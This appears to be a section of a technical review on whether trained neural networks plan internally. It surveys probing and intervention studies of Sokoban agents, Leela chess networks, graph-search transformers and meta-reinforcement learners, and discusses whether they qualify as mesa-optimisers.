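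The third layer's output goes back to the first layer, and the whole stack runs again. Each run is called a tick, and the agent runs three ticks before every move, so it performs nine layers of computation in sequence. A small final network then reads the memory and chooses a direction. The memory carries over from one move to the next.

Guez and colleagues reported that the DRC needed relatively little training data, could handle more boxes than it had trained with, and solved more levels if it had to wait before its first move. They concluded that it was planning. In later comparisons, it rivalled or beat MuZero, an agent with a built-in search. Taufeeque and colleagues repeated the training and also trained a ResNet, a feedforward network with no memory between moves. The table shows how the DRC and the ResNet performed on medium-difficulty levels that neither had seen.

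| Network | Parameters | Solved after 100 million training steps | Solved after 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, three layers and three ticks | 1.29 million | 47.9% | 76.6% |
| ResNet | 3.07 million | 18.6% | 59.4% |

The gap almost disappeared on the easiest test levels, where the DRC solved 99.3 per cent and the ResNet 97.9 per cent. The smaller network did clearly better on harder levels, so size was not the deciding factor. But the two designs differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from memory. It also doesn't show whether either network plans.

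### Reading a plan from the memory

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a DRC with three layers and three ticks. They trained it on 250 million transitions, where a transition is one move and its result. They used essentially the criteria for internal planning, which require the agent to form plans, evaluate them and act on them.

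Bush and colleagues guessed that a Sokoban agent would store its plan square by square. For each square, they looked for the direction in which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each could be up, down, left, right or never. The correct answers can't be determined from the board alone because they depend on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers filled them in after each episode had ended.

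Bush and colleagues then trained probes to predict these answers from the memory for a single square. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to compute the answers itself. As a check, they also trained probes on the picture of the level. They scored both kinds with F1, which combines how often a probe's positive answers are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and reaches 1 for perfect prediction. For box pushes, probes on the second layer's memory scored between 0.91 and 0.93 in each of the four directions. Probes on the picture scored zero in three directions and 0.31 in the fourth. Even when given a patch of nine squares, the picture probes scored only about 0.4.

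When the predictions are drawn as arrows on the board, they usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow from tick to tick, forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several places at once. In one example, the first route takes a box down through a corridor, where the box would cut the agent off from another box. A few ticks later, the arrows show a longer route that avoids the corridor. In other examples, two boxes start with routes to the same target, and one then switches to a different target.

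Bush and colleagues take such changes as signs that the agent evaluates its plans. But they chose these examples from levels they had designed by hand, and seeing the arrows change isn't enough to tell why they changed. Altered levels are more informative. The arrows still connected boxes to targets when there were five or six boxes, and even when the agent was missing from the board. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route partway through a level, a new route appeared around it. But when they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan didn't change in two of the five examples they show. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop working on them. A procedure that compared all available routes again at every step would have found the shorter one.

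### Extra thinking time

Extra time should help a network that is still working out a plan, but not one that only looks up stored responses. Bush and colleagues tested this by making their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows in all three layers predicted what the agent later did increasingly well.

They also built levels around the blocked corridor described earlier, with a box next to a target at its mouth. The obvious first push would earn a point but make the level impossible. If the agent discovers this by extending a route back from the far end, longer corridors should take more time, and they did. The agent needed no extra steps to solve at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2, two extra steps for length 10, and three for length 14. The arrows showed a path growing back along the corridor,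 and the agent's first push changed when the path reached the mouth.

This pattern is hard to explain with a fixed rule such as "don't block corridors", because the rule would apply equally quickly to a corridor of any length. The time the network's computation takes must depend on distance, but that alone doesn't show that the network compares plans, because any process that passes information from square to square would take longer in a longer corridor.

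Taufeeque and colleagues found that six steps of waiting raised the success rate on medium levels by 4.7 per cent, and that the benefit fell slightly when the agent waited more than 16 steps. Levels with longer solutions tended to need more waiting. On levels that the agent solved only after waiting, its usual mistake without waiting was to put the first box on a target about four steps too early.

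The agent had also found a way to get this time for itself. In some levels it walks in a small circle without touching a box and comes back to where it started. Each step costs 0.1 points and changes nothing on the board, so one might expect training to eliminate the habit. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles in medium levels, most of them starting within the first five steps, and checked in several ways whether the agent was using them to plan:

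- On hard levels, the plan's F1 score was 51 per cent at the start of a cycle, against 68 per cent at the same point in other episodes. It then improved by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 points otherwise.
- Six forced steps of waiting at the start removed about three-quarters of the early cycles.
- When they replaced a cycle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in 60 per cent of levels or more.
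- When they trained new agents that could stand still for a smaller penalty, the agents stood still more often, while the total number of steps spent in cycles or standing still stayed roughly constant.

These results are consistent with each other. Some of the cycles were probably accidental, since the improvements during cycles overlap with those at other times. But the simplest explanation for most of the cycles is that training rewarded the agent for delaying irreversible moves until its plan was better.

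### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues then intervened on the memory to test whether it controls what the agent does. A trained probe contains a list of 32 numbers, $w_k$, for each answer $k$, such as "push right" or "never". They added this list to the memory $g_{x,y}$ of the square at position $(x,y)$:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They did this in 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and in another 200 where it could push one box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short option. The edit marked every square on the short option as "never" and added an arrow at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as a success only if the agent then solved the level using the long option. For comparison, they made the same edits with random lists of numbers of similar size.

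| Layer edited | Agent's path: trained probe | Agent's path: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The results of random edits to the agent's path varied widely, with a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points in every layer, so their averages are a rough baseline. The trained edits gave far more consistent results, and the contrast between trained and random edits is clearest in the third layer for both paths and box routes.

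A further experiment suggests that such edits work through the agent's plan rather than steering it step by step. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a corridor that the agent must not block, and without waiting time it failed all of them. They then added a single arrow at the mouth of the corridor, as if the agent already planned to step there later. With this edit, the agent could solve levels it had failed, because it first pushed the nearby box out of the way. The arrow for a later step had changed an earlier push. The edit worked well in the second layer, where directly adding an arrow for the box worked no better than a random edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan at this layer or just after it.

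Edits had weaker effects in ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square at a time at about 24,000 moments from the hard Boxoban set. Edits to a box's direction worked in 49.3 per cent of cases on average, and in 82.5 per cent of cases at least one of the three alternative directions worked. For edits to the agent's own path, the corresponding figures were only 7.1 and 20.7 per cent. The contrast with the 98.8 per cent above is probably due to the method, since Bush and colleagues used simple levels, edited whole routes and repeated the edits at every step. The low success rate of path edits also suggests that the plan is mainly about boxes, and that the agent's path follows from it. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped editing, the agent usually formed and followed a better plan. It also tended not to make pushes that would obviously trap a box, even when edited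 to do so.

### When planning appears, and in which networks

Planning appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their agent every million transitions for the first 50 million and trained new probes on each copy. The plans became easier to read over the same period in which the agent began to solve extra levels when it had time to wait. This is only a correlation, and both might have improved simply because the agent was getting better at the game. But the copies whose plans improved most during the wait also gained most from waiting, which links the benefit more closely to the plan.

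In the longer training run by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit from waiting appeared within the first 70 million of 2 billion steps. On hard levels the benefit grew slightly until about 200 million steps, while on medium levels it slowly shrank. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent developed better heuristics for when to think.

Several other designs seem to plan. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC that runs one tick per move, a DRC with extra ticks, and a ResNet that plays Sokoban. They also have preliminary results from a DRC that plays Mini PacMan. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a DRC with one layer and one tick forms plans, improves them while waiting, and walks in circles, but plans less well over long distances. They also found a plan that affects behaviour in a ResNet, although a ResNet cannot continue its computation while it waits.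 Memory between moves therefore helps with Sokoban but isn't necessary for a network to represent a plan.

The evidence still covers a narrow range of tasks and networks. Bush and colleagues say it remains unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. Their main agent and those trained by Taufeeque and colleagues all learned from the same large collection of levels, so the results do not show how much variety in the levels a network needs before it plans instead of memorising.

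### How routes grow and disappear

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) went beyond probes and worked out part of the network's algorithm from its weights. They examined the DRC from the 2024 study, which has 96 channels across three layers. Each channel holds one number per square, and many channels have a simple meaning. For example, a high number on a square in a "push right" channel means that the agent plans to push a box right from there. Taufeeque and colleagues call these *path channels* and counted 59, including some for the agent's own movement and some that combine directions.

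To test whether these channels hold the plan, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 per cent when they did this to all 59 path channels, and by 10.5 per cent when they did it to the 37 other channels. Erasing 37 path channels chosen at random still caused a drop of 41.3 per cent, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels.

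The network builds a route in small steps. If a box is at the left end of an empty row and a target is at the right end, the weights that read the picture start by adding activity to the "push right" channel near the box and the target. Other weights, called plan extension kernels, then copy this activity to neighbouring squares. One set extends the route to the right from the box, and another to the left from the target, until the two parts meet. Further kernels copy activity from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn a corner. They are weaker than the kernels that extend a route straight ahead, so routes usually turn only when something blocks them.

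These kernels encode where a box ends up after a push, so they are part of a learned world model. Richens and colleagues proved only that certain agents must contain such a model, but this network can be seen using one to build a plan.

The same kernels also remove bad routes. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers in the path channels. When a growing route runs into a wall, the kernels carry these negative numbers back along the route and erase its last few squares, which allows another branch to grow. In one large level, a route extending back from the target went straight at a junction, turned at a wall and then hit a dead end. The activity retreated to the junction and spread along the other branch, which led to the box. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative numbers near the dead end to be positive, the activity didn't retreat, and the network drew a route through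 the wall.

They tested this more widely in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan faded next to a negative square. In channels for pushes more than about ten steps away, making that square positive prevented the fading in 85.1 per cent of cases. In channels for nearer pushes, it worked in only 48.9 per cent, probably because negative numbers have other functions there.

If two routes for the same box survive, they compete: on each square, activity in one direction's channel suppresses activity in the others, so a small advantage quickly grows until one route is left. When Taufeeque and colleagues cut the connections between the "down" and "right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active. This competition developed between about 10 million and 19 million steps, in the first 1 per cent of training. The researchers also found path channels, extension kernels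 and signs of competition in four other networks they had trained separately, so the algorithm isn't specific to one training run.

Each time the network extends a route, the signal weakens slightly, and routes fade out on boards much larger than the ones used in training. With a modified output stage that let it play on larger boards, the DRC solved simple zig-zag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, however long it waited. Strengthening the relevant weights by a factor of 1.2 extended this to 25 squares, but larger increases could leave the plan stuck in a loop. A textbook search would solve such a level at any size, given enough time and memory. Taufeeque and colleagues also couldn't explain how the agent switches between boxes, or why moving it by one square sometimes changes which plan it picks.

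### Is it a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues reached different conclusions in their two papers. In 2024, they reported, with low confidence, that the DRC does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They hadn't found two plans in the network's memory at the same time, or any score attached to a plan. They also found that the waiting time a level needed was unrelated to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. In 2025, they concluded that the network settles "in the affirmative" whether agentic mesa-optimisers exist.

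Their later work fills some of the gaps by showing that the network holds competing routes in memory at once, has a way of rejecting routes that hit obstacles, and has a mechanism that chooses between the remaining routes. The network compares routes as it runs, on levels it has never seen, and interfering with the comparison changes the result in predictable ways, so this is more than a learned heuristic. The DRC therefore does internal planning, at least in Sokoban. Like most good search programs, it relies heavily on heuristics, such as its preference for straight lines. Its failure to match A* is evidence only against an A*-like search, because A* examines positions one after another and the DRC extends many routes in parallel.

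Whether the DRC has an explicit objective is much less clear. Taufeeque and colleagues propose that activity in the path channels works like a learned estimate of value, since targets support a route, obstacles weaken it, and the network follows the strongest route. Their own experiment shows that this estimate is rough. They built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and started the network with both routes drawn except for the last two squares of each. The training penalty for each move should favour the shorter route, but the network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, the network chose the shorter one.

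The network therefore seems to choose whichever route connects to the target first and most strongly. Routes grow a square at a time, so short ones normally connect sooner, and the agent usually behaves as if it were minimising moves. But the path channels don't measure route length. If this procedure has an objective, it is something like "connect each box to a target", which overlaps with the base objective but leaves out the penalty for moving. The difference is harmless in ordinary levels, and only an artificial starting state exposed it.

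Hubinger and colleagues' definition of a mesa-optimiser requires an objective that the system explicitly represents. The DRC represents where the targets are, but its standard for judging routes is spread across the weights that start, extend and suppress those routes. The experiments changed which route the agent took, but not what counted as a good route. On a strict reading of the definition, the DRC is therefore an agent that searches without a clearly identified mesa-objective. On a looser reading, the standard can be built into the search procedure, and the DRC is a small agentic mesa-optimiser whose goal concerns only the boxes on the board.

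## Search in networks trained to predict moves and paths

The Sokoban agents learned from reward, but a network can also learn to play by imitating a stronger player. This has been studied most in chess, where the stronger player is usually a program that searches. The question is whether a network trained to copy the results of a search learns to search too.

### Strong play without a search program

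Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that uses search, to estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. They then trained transformers on the resulting 15.3 billion examples to predict the estimate from the position and the move. To choose a move, a short program runs the network on each legal move and plays the one with the highest predicted chance of winning, without trying out any of the opponent's replies.

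The table shows how these networks did in a tournament and on 10,000 puzzles. Elo is a rating scale on which a player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about 91 per cent.

| System | Tree search at run time | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy network alone | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
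| Leela's policy network alone | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

Only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the puzzle scores. But the network could produce the same estimates either by working through the likely continuations or by recognising patterns that usually turn out well, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once. Stockfish had already searched when it labelled the data, and the network only had to reproduce its answers. The comparison between moves also happens outside the network, in the program that runs it on each move.

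The 270-million-parameter network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, so many people call it grandmaster-level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the label goes beyond the evidence, since ratings depend on the pool of opponents and nobody has tested such networks in slow games.

For a harder test, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025, *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*) trained a chess network of the same size and gave it positions very unlike its training data. The network consistently chose legal moves and played well in unusual puzzles. In Chess960, which shuffles the pieces' starting squares, it adapted its strategy to some extent but played worse than programs that search. Such programs also beat these networks at ordinary chess, so the Chess960 result is only weak evidence that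 the network relies on familiar patterns.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search. The search visits promising moves more often, and the network learns to predict each move's share of the visits. The network is therefore trained by imitation, and the expert is a search program guided by an earlier network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies a Leela network with the search removed, so that it picks its move in one pass through 15 layers. The network stores separate information for each of the 64 squares, which let the researchers intervene on one square at a time.

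In one puzzle used by Jenner and colleagues, White moves a knight to the square g6, Black must capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The checkmate is the third move, counting both players' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activity on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move. To test this, they ran the network on a slightly altered board and copied its activity on a single square into its run on the original board. They chose alterations that changed this network's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network, so that the test would detect more than simple heuristics.

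Across 22,500 puzzles, replacing the activity on the third move's destination square in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to reducing the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. The largest effect from any other square in each puzzle, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, averaged less than a third as much, measured in log odds.

One attention connection carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's destination. Cutting this connection, which changes only one number out of about 1.5 million, made the network substantially less likely to choose the correct move in more than 10 per cent of puzzles. Other parts of the network pass information along the lines on which a rook, bishop or knight can move. In puzzles with longer solutions, blocking the parts that matched the third move's piece had a similarly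 large effect in 60 per cent of cases. A probe could predict the third move's destination with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained network.

Jenner and colleagues' results are good evidence of look-ahead, but only in selected positions. They started with 900,000 puzzles and kept those that their network solved and a weaker one did not. In 83 per cent of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply lands on the square of the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. The researchers also found no comparable effect for the opponent's reply, and suggest this is because the reply was usually obvious. But a search program has to consider what the opponent might do, so the evidence for search is incomplete.

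In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The fifth move's square affected the first move in most types of puzzle, most strongly when each of the opponent's replies captured the piece that had just moved. The seventh move's square had a weak effect, and Cruz thinks that distance is near the network's limit. The connection that Jenner and colleagues found also carries information back from the fifth move, so the network seems to reuse some components at different distances. Probes could read some information about the opponent's replies, but interventions on those replies still had no significant direct effect. Cruz could not determine whether the network was planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

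### Does the network compare moves?

Search requires comparing several lines of play, and Jenner and colleagues tested only whether the network looks ahead along one. Cruz looked at 609 puzzles with two good first moves, each of which the network chose about half the time. Changing the network's activity on the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is partly automatic, because the probabilities must add up to one, so lowering one move's probability raises the rest. Still, the result suggests that the network follows both lines and that the later moves affect its choice of first move.

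Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar arrangement in a newer Leela network. They broke its activity into simpler features, many of which they could interpret, such as "this square is within reach of the opponent's rook". For each of the network's two preferred moves, they identified the 100 features that most influenced its probability. The two sets overlapped by only 7 per cent on average, and by 1.6 per cent when the network was confident. Removing a feature also affected later features for the same move much more than those for the other move. The network therefore seems to assess candidate moves mostly in parallel and compare their scores at the end, unlike the Sokoban agent, whose competing routes suppress one another as they grow.

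The assessments can be poor. In one position White could give checkmate by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and preferred a pawn capture. Any program that searched one move ahead would have found the checkmate. When Lin and colleagues removed a different white pawn, seemingly unrelated to the checkmate, the probability rose to 91.7 per cent. Removing only the feature that detects this pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues think the pawn made the network overvalue defence.

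Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek showed in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) that such failures are common in the network that Jenner and colleagues studied. They skipped the later layers to see which move the network would choose at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The look-ahead mechanism still worked in these puzzles. Activity on the third move's square affected the correct move's probability, and probes could predict the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

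The late layers seem to favour safe play and so override these moves. Most of the lost solutions involved sacrifices, which the network usually replaced with quiet moves. When Sandmann and colleagues changed the activity in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129, so the safer move was sometimes correct.

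When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the lost puzzles, the correct move received 93.1 per cent of the visits on average, so the training target does not explain the network's mistakes. The network also has a separate output that predicts the result of the game, and in 97 per cent of the lost puzzles this output rated the position after the correct move above the position after the move the network chose. The network therefore does not simply choose the move that leads to the position it would rate highest. It has a working look-ahead mechanism, but what that mechanism finds is one of several influences on the chosen move, which makes it hard to describe the network as a mesa-optimiser with a single objective.

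Miłosz and colleagues tested the effect of replacing imitation with reward. They trained a strong Leela network for about 2,000 more steps on the results of games it played against itself without search, and penalised it for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent and its accuracy on mate-in-four puzzles from 77 to 81 per cent, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly.

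In this case, at least, a short period of reward mainly brought out abilities that imitation had already produced. In 71 per cent of the original network's failures, the solution was its second choice, and the new training recovered no solution to which the original had assigned a probability below about 5 per cent. Reward also didn't make the network look further ahead by default. Without the penalty, the network got better at short mates but much worse at long ones. A network that trained only on puzzles made the largest tactical gains but lost about 260 Elo points in ordinary play.

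### Finding paths in mazes and trees

Chess networks are so complicated that no one has worked out their whole algorithm. Mazes and graphs are easier to study because researchers can generate as many examples as they need and know which methods solve them. Ivanitskiy, Räuker and colleagues chose mazes for this reason. Their project description, *Understanding mesa-optimization using toy models*, proposed training small transformers, similar to language models, to find the shortest path through a maze and then examining them for internal search.

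Their 2023 study used probes to find internal representations of the maze's layout, but they struggled to change the network's behaviour by intervening on these representations. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (2024) instead uses sparse autoencoders, additional networks that separate mixed activity into simpler features. It identifies features for individual connections in the maze and concludes that the transformers use their internal map. As with the agents in the world-model theorems, the map alone doesn't show that the network compares routes.

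Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, identified the algorithm a small transformer uses to find paths through trees. They trained it on 150,000 trees, each written as a shuffled list of connections, to give the path from the root to a goal. It was right on 99.7 per cent of 15,000 new trees. The network starts at the goal and works backwards, one connection per layer. If the path is too long to trace in the available layers, it also works backwards from other nodes at the same time and uses these partial paths to find the next step. When this isn't enough, it makes an informed guess.

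The network solves what looks like a planning problem without comparing alternatives. It works backwards from the goal, and every node in a tree has only one parent, so there is only one path to follow. This isn't search by Hubinger and colleagues' definition, although someone who saw only the network's answers might well assume it was.

### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

General graphs are harder, because a node may have several incoming and outgoing connections. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Kim, He and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on graphs with one-way connections and no loops. Given a graph, a start node and a goal node, the network had to name the next node on a path from the start to the goal. They measured difficulty by how many steps the network had to look ahead to tell the right branch from the wrong ones.

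Performance depended heavily on the training graphs. Graphs with random connections rarely require much look-ahead, and a network trained on them did badly even at five steps, although its training had included such cases. Saparov and colleagues then designed a balanced set in which simple heuristics fail and all amounts of look-ahead are equally common. A six-layer network trained on 883 million examples from this set was nearly perfect on every type of graph they tested. When they limited training to 12 steps of look-ahead, the network could solve graphs that needed 13 or 14 steps but no more. These results fit the theoretical argument that networks learn to search only on tasks without useful shortcuts, and they suggest that even a network that has learned to search may not search far beyond the distances it trained on.

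Saparov and colleagues found that the network keeps a list for each node of the other nodes reachable from it. If node 3 is reachable from node 1, and node 5 from node 3, the next layer can add node 5 to node 1's list. The network does this for all nodes at once, so each layer can join two paths of the greatest length found so far. Let $r_\ell$ be the greatest distance covered after $\ell$ layers, with $r_0 = 1$ for the connections in the input. Then, in the ideal case,

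$$r_{\ell+1} = 2r_\ell, \qquad \text{so} \qquad r_\ell = 2^\ell.$$

Depth still limits the search, but a path of 32 connections needs only five layers this way, whereas a network that adds one connection per layer would need 31. Sanford and colleagues also found, in theoretical work, that the number of layers needed to tell whether two nodes are connected grows only with the logarithm of the graph's size.

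This network comes closer to search than the one that works backwards through trees, because it chooses between branches according to where they lead. But the goal node is part of the input, and there is no evidence that the network has any objective beyond reaching it.

The shortcut also requires the whole graph to be in the input, with a place to store each node's list. In chess the input contains one position, and the number of possible future positions multiplies with every move. A network can't keep a list for each of them, so it has to select a few lines of play, and assessing a later move may depend on working out the earlier ones first. This may be why the effects in Leela fade by the seventh move, although nobody has tested whether more layers would extend them to later moves.

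Saparov and colleagues also found that the task became harder to learn as the graphs grew, and that adding parameters did not solve the problem. They concluded that larger transformers would not learn robust search through standard training. This extrapolates from experiments on small networks, but it suggests that the difficulty comes from the training method as much as from the architecture.

### When the training signal hides the problem

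Later work has concentrated on the training method, often using a task Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced in 2024. In this task, several separate arms extend from a central node, and the network has to write out the arm that ends at a given goal. Only the first step is hard, because once the network is on the right arm, it can find each further node by looking up a single connection.

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains why ordinary next-word training handles this badly. During training the network is always given the correct path so far, so it quickly learns the lookup rule, which works for every node after the first. Only the first node in each example is then left to train it to choose the right arm. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to this objective, since transformers can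 represent a solution and can learn one when the objective changes slightly. Saparov and colleagues' networks avoided the problem because they were trained to predict only the next node, so every example trained the difficult choice.

One remedy is to train the network to predict further ahead. In *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers* (2025), a version of GPT-2, an older language model, solved several sizes of the task after being trained this way. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that a network trained to predict the order of upcoming words reached perfect accuracy on graphs with five arms of length five, where predicting several words at once failed. Predicting further ahead may also help in chess. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) gives an example in which a network designed to take account of future moves found a rook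 sacrifice that a next-move predictor misjudged, but a single example is weak evidence.

Networks trained with these objectives can still solve the task without comparing routes. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) examined two-layer transformers trained on a small version of the task and found that they worked backwards from the goal. A larger eight-layer network did the same. Only one path leads from the goal back to the centre, so the networks had again learned a method that avoids search. Changing the objective helped them find a solution, but whether that solution required any comparison depended on the structure of the task.

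### Adding more steps

A network can also get past the limit on depth by repeating its computation, as the recurrent Sokoban agent does. A looped transformer would send its activity through the same layers several times, so it would have to learn a routine, such as joining two paths, only once. It could then repeat the routine more often for a larger graph, although training would still have to find a routine that is useful to repeat.

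Writing out intermediate steps has a similar effect without changing the architecture. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that a network with a single layer can find a path in a tree by writing out the path from the goal back to the root, one node at a time, and then writing it again in reverse. Without these written steps, the network would need many layers to find the path.

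Graphs with real choices need more than this, because a network that writes only the path can take a wrong turn at any branch. To be sure of avoiding wrong turns, it must search internally before it writes the next node. Alternatively, it can write out its mistakes as well. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) studies depth-first search, which follows one branch until it reaches the goal or a dead end, then goes back to try another. Each step needs little computation, and the text records where the search has been.

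Saparov and colleagues trained transformers to write out a depth-first search of this kind. The networks learned this more easily than the internal version, and the number of layers they needed no longer depended on graph size. They still struggled with larger graphs. Other researchers have proved that a transformer with enough written steps can perform any computation, but these proofs don't show that training will find the right parameters.

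*On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) describes transformers that learned to find the shortest route through a graph from written examples of a solver's work, some efficient and some inefficient. In the efficient examples, the solver kept a table of the best partial routes to avoid repeating work. The transformers predicted the inefficient examples with more confidence, which the study attributes to a bias in what they learn easily. A network trained by prediction may therefore learn to write out a search because the text is easy to predict, even when a shorter method would give the same answer.

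## Networks that learn how to learn

The Sokoban and chess networks handled new positions, but the rules never changed. In other tasks, something important changes from one episode to the next, such as which of two levers pays out more often. No fixed choice is always right, so a network can do well only if it finds out which lever is better and then uses that information. Training on many such tasks can produce a network that learns within each one while its parameters stay fixed, which researchers call meta-learning. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes this as two loops. In the outer loop, the base optimiser slowly adjusts the parameters. The inner loop runs in the network's temporary activity and can continue after the outer loop has stopped.

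### Learning from reward within an episode

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained recurrent networks with an ordinary model-free method. At each step the network received its previous action and the resulting reward, which it could keep in memory. Each episode began with a new task and a blank memory. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, used a similar set-up but let the network attempt each task several times, keeping its memory between attempts. Training maximised the total reward over all the attempts, so exploring in the first attempt could be worthwhile if it led to more reward in later ones. As *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes in a review of this work, nobody has to program the exploration in, because the objective already makes it worthwhile.

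The simplest task is a two-armed bandit, a machine with two levers. Each lever pays 1 with its own fixed probability and otherwise pays nothing. In the version used by Wang and colleagues, both probabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the player has 100 pulls. If a lever has paid $s$ times in $m$ pulls, the best estimate of its probability is

$$\frac{s+1}{m+2}$$

Suppose lever A has paid three times in five pulls and lever B is untried. The estimated chance of a payout is 4/7, or about 0.57, for A and 0.5 for B, so a player who thinks only about the next pull will choose A. But 95 pulls remain. If the player tries B once and it pays, the estimate for B rises to 2/3 and the player can stay with B. If it doesn't, the player can go back to A. Even this crude plan earns about 58.7 on average over the remaining pulls, compared with 54.3 for staying with A. With only two pulls left,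 the same plan would earn less on average than staying with A. A good player therefore explores early and exploits later, and needs to know how many pulls are left.

Wang and colleagues trained a network with 48 memory units on 20,000 episodes of this task, then tested it with its parameters frozen. It lost less reward to bad choices than two standard hand-written methods, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this kind of problem. These results are averages over the best five of 100 training configurations, so they don't show how well such training usually works. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's input, its performance fell to chance, which confirms that it was using rewards to learn within the episode.

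Duan and colleagues varied the number of levers and pulls. The table gives the average total reward for three of their nine combinations.

| Levers | Pulls | Random choice | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 | 500 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network fell clearly behind the Gittins index only in the largest problem. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method's choices, and it then performed as well as that method. The network could therefore represent a better learning procedure than the one it had learned from reward. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) says that such training approximates the best possible strategy if the network is expressive enough and training finds the global optimum. Here,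 training by reward seems to have missed the global optimum. Imitation produced a stronger inner learner than reward did, although it depended on an expert that already explored well.

The same pattern appeared in randomly generated environments with 10 states and 5 actions, where actions also affect what happens next. With 10 attempts per environment, the network beat all the hand-written methods that Duan and colleagues tested, probably because it had learned to stop exploring sooner. With 100 attempts, several of those methods beat the network.

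### What the inner learner depends on

The learning procedure that training produces is fitted to the training tasks. Wang and colleagues showed this with bandits in which one lever's probability of reward was always 1 minus the other's, so each pull gave information about both levers. Networks trained on these bandits did about as well on them as the Gittins index, and better than networks trained on independent levers. They did worse when the levers were independent. The difficulty of the training tasks also mattered. Networks trained on levers with probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 transferred to the harder case of 0.4 and 0.6, but networks trained only on the harder case transferred poorly to the other linked bandits.

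As in the environment-diversity model, different tasks must require different behaviour. They must also share enough structure for experience with one to help with another.

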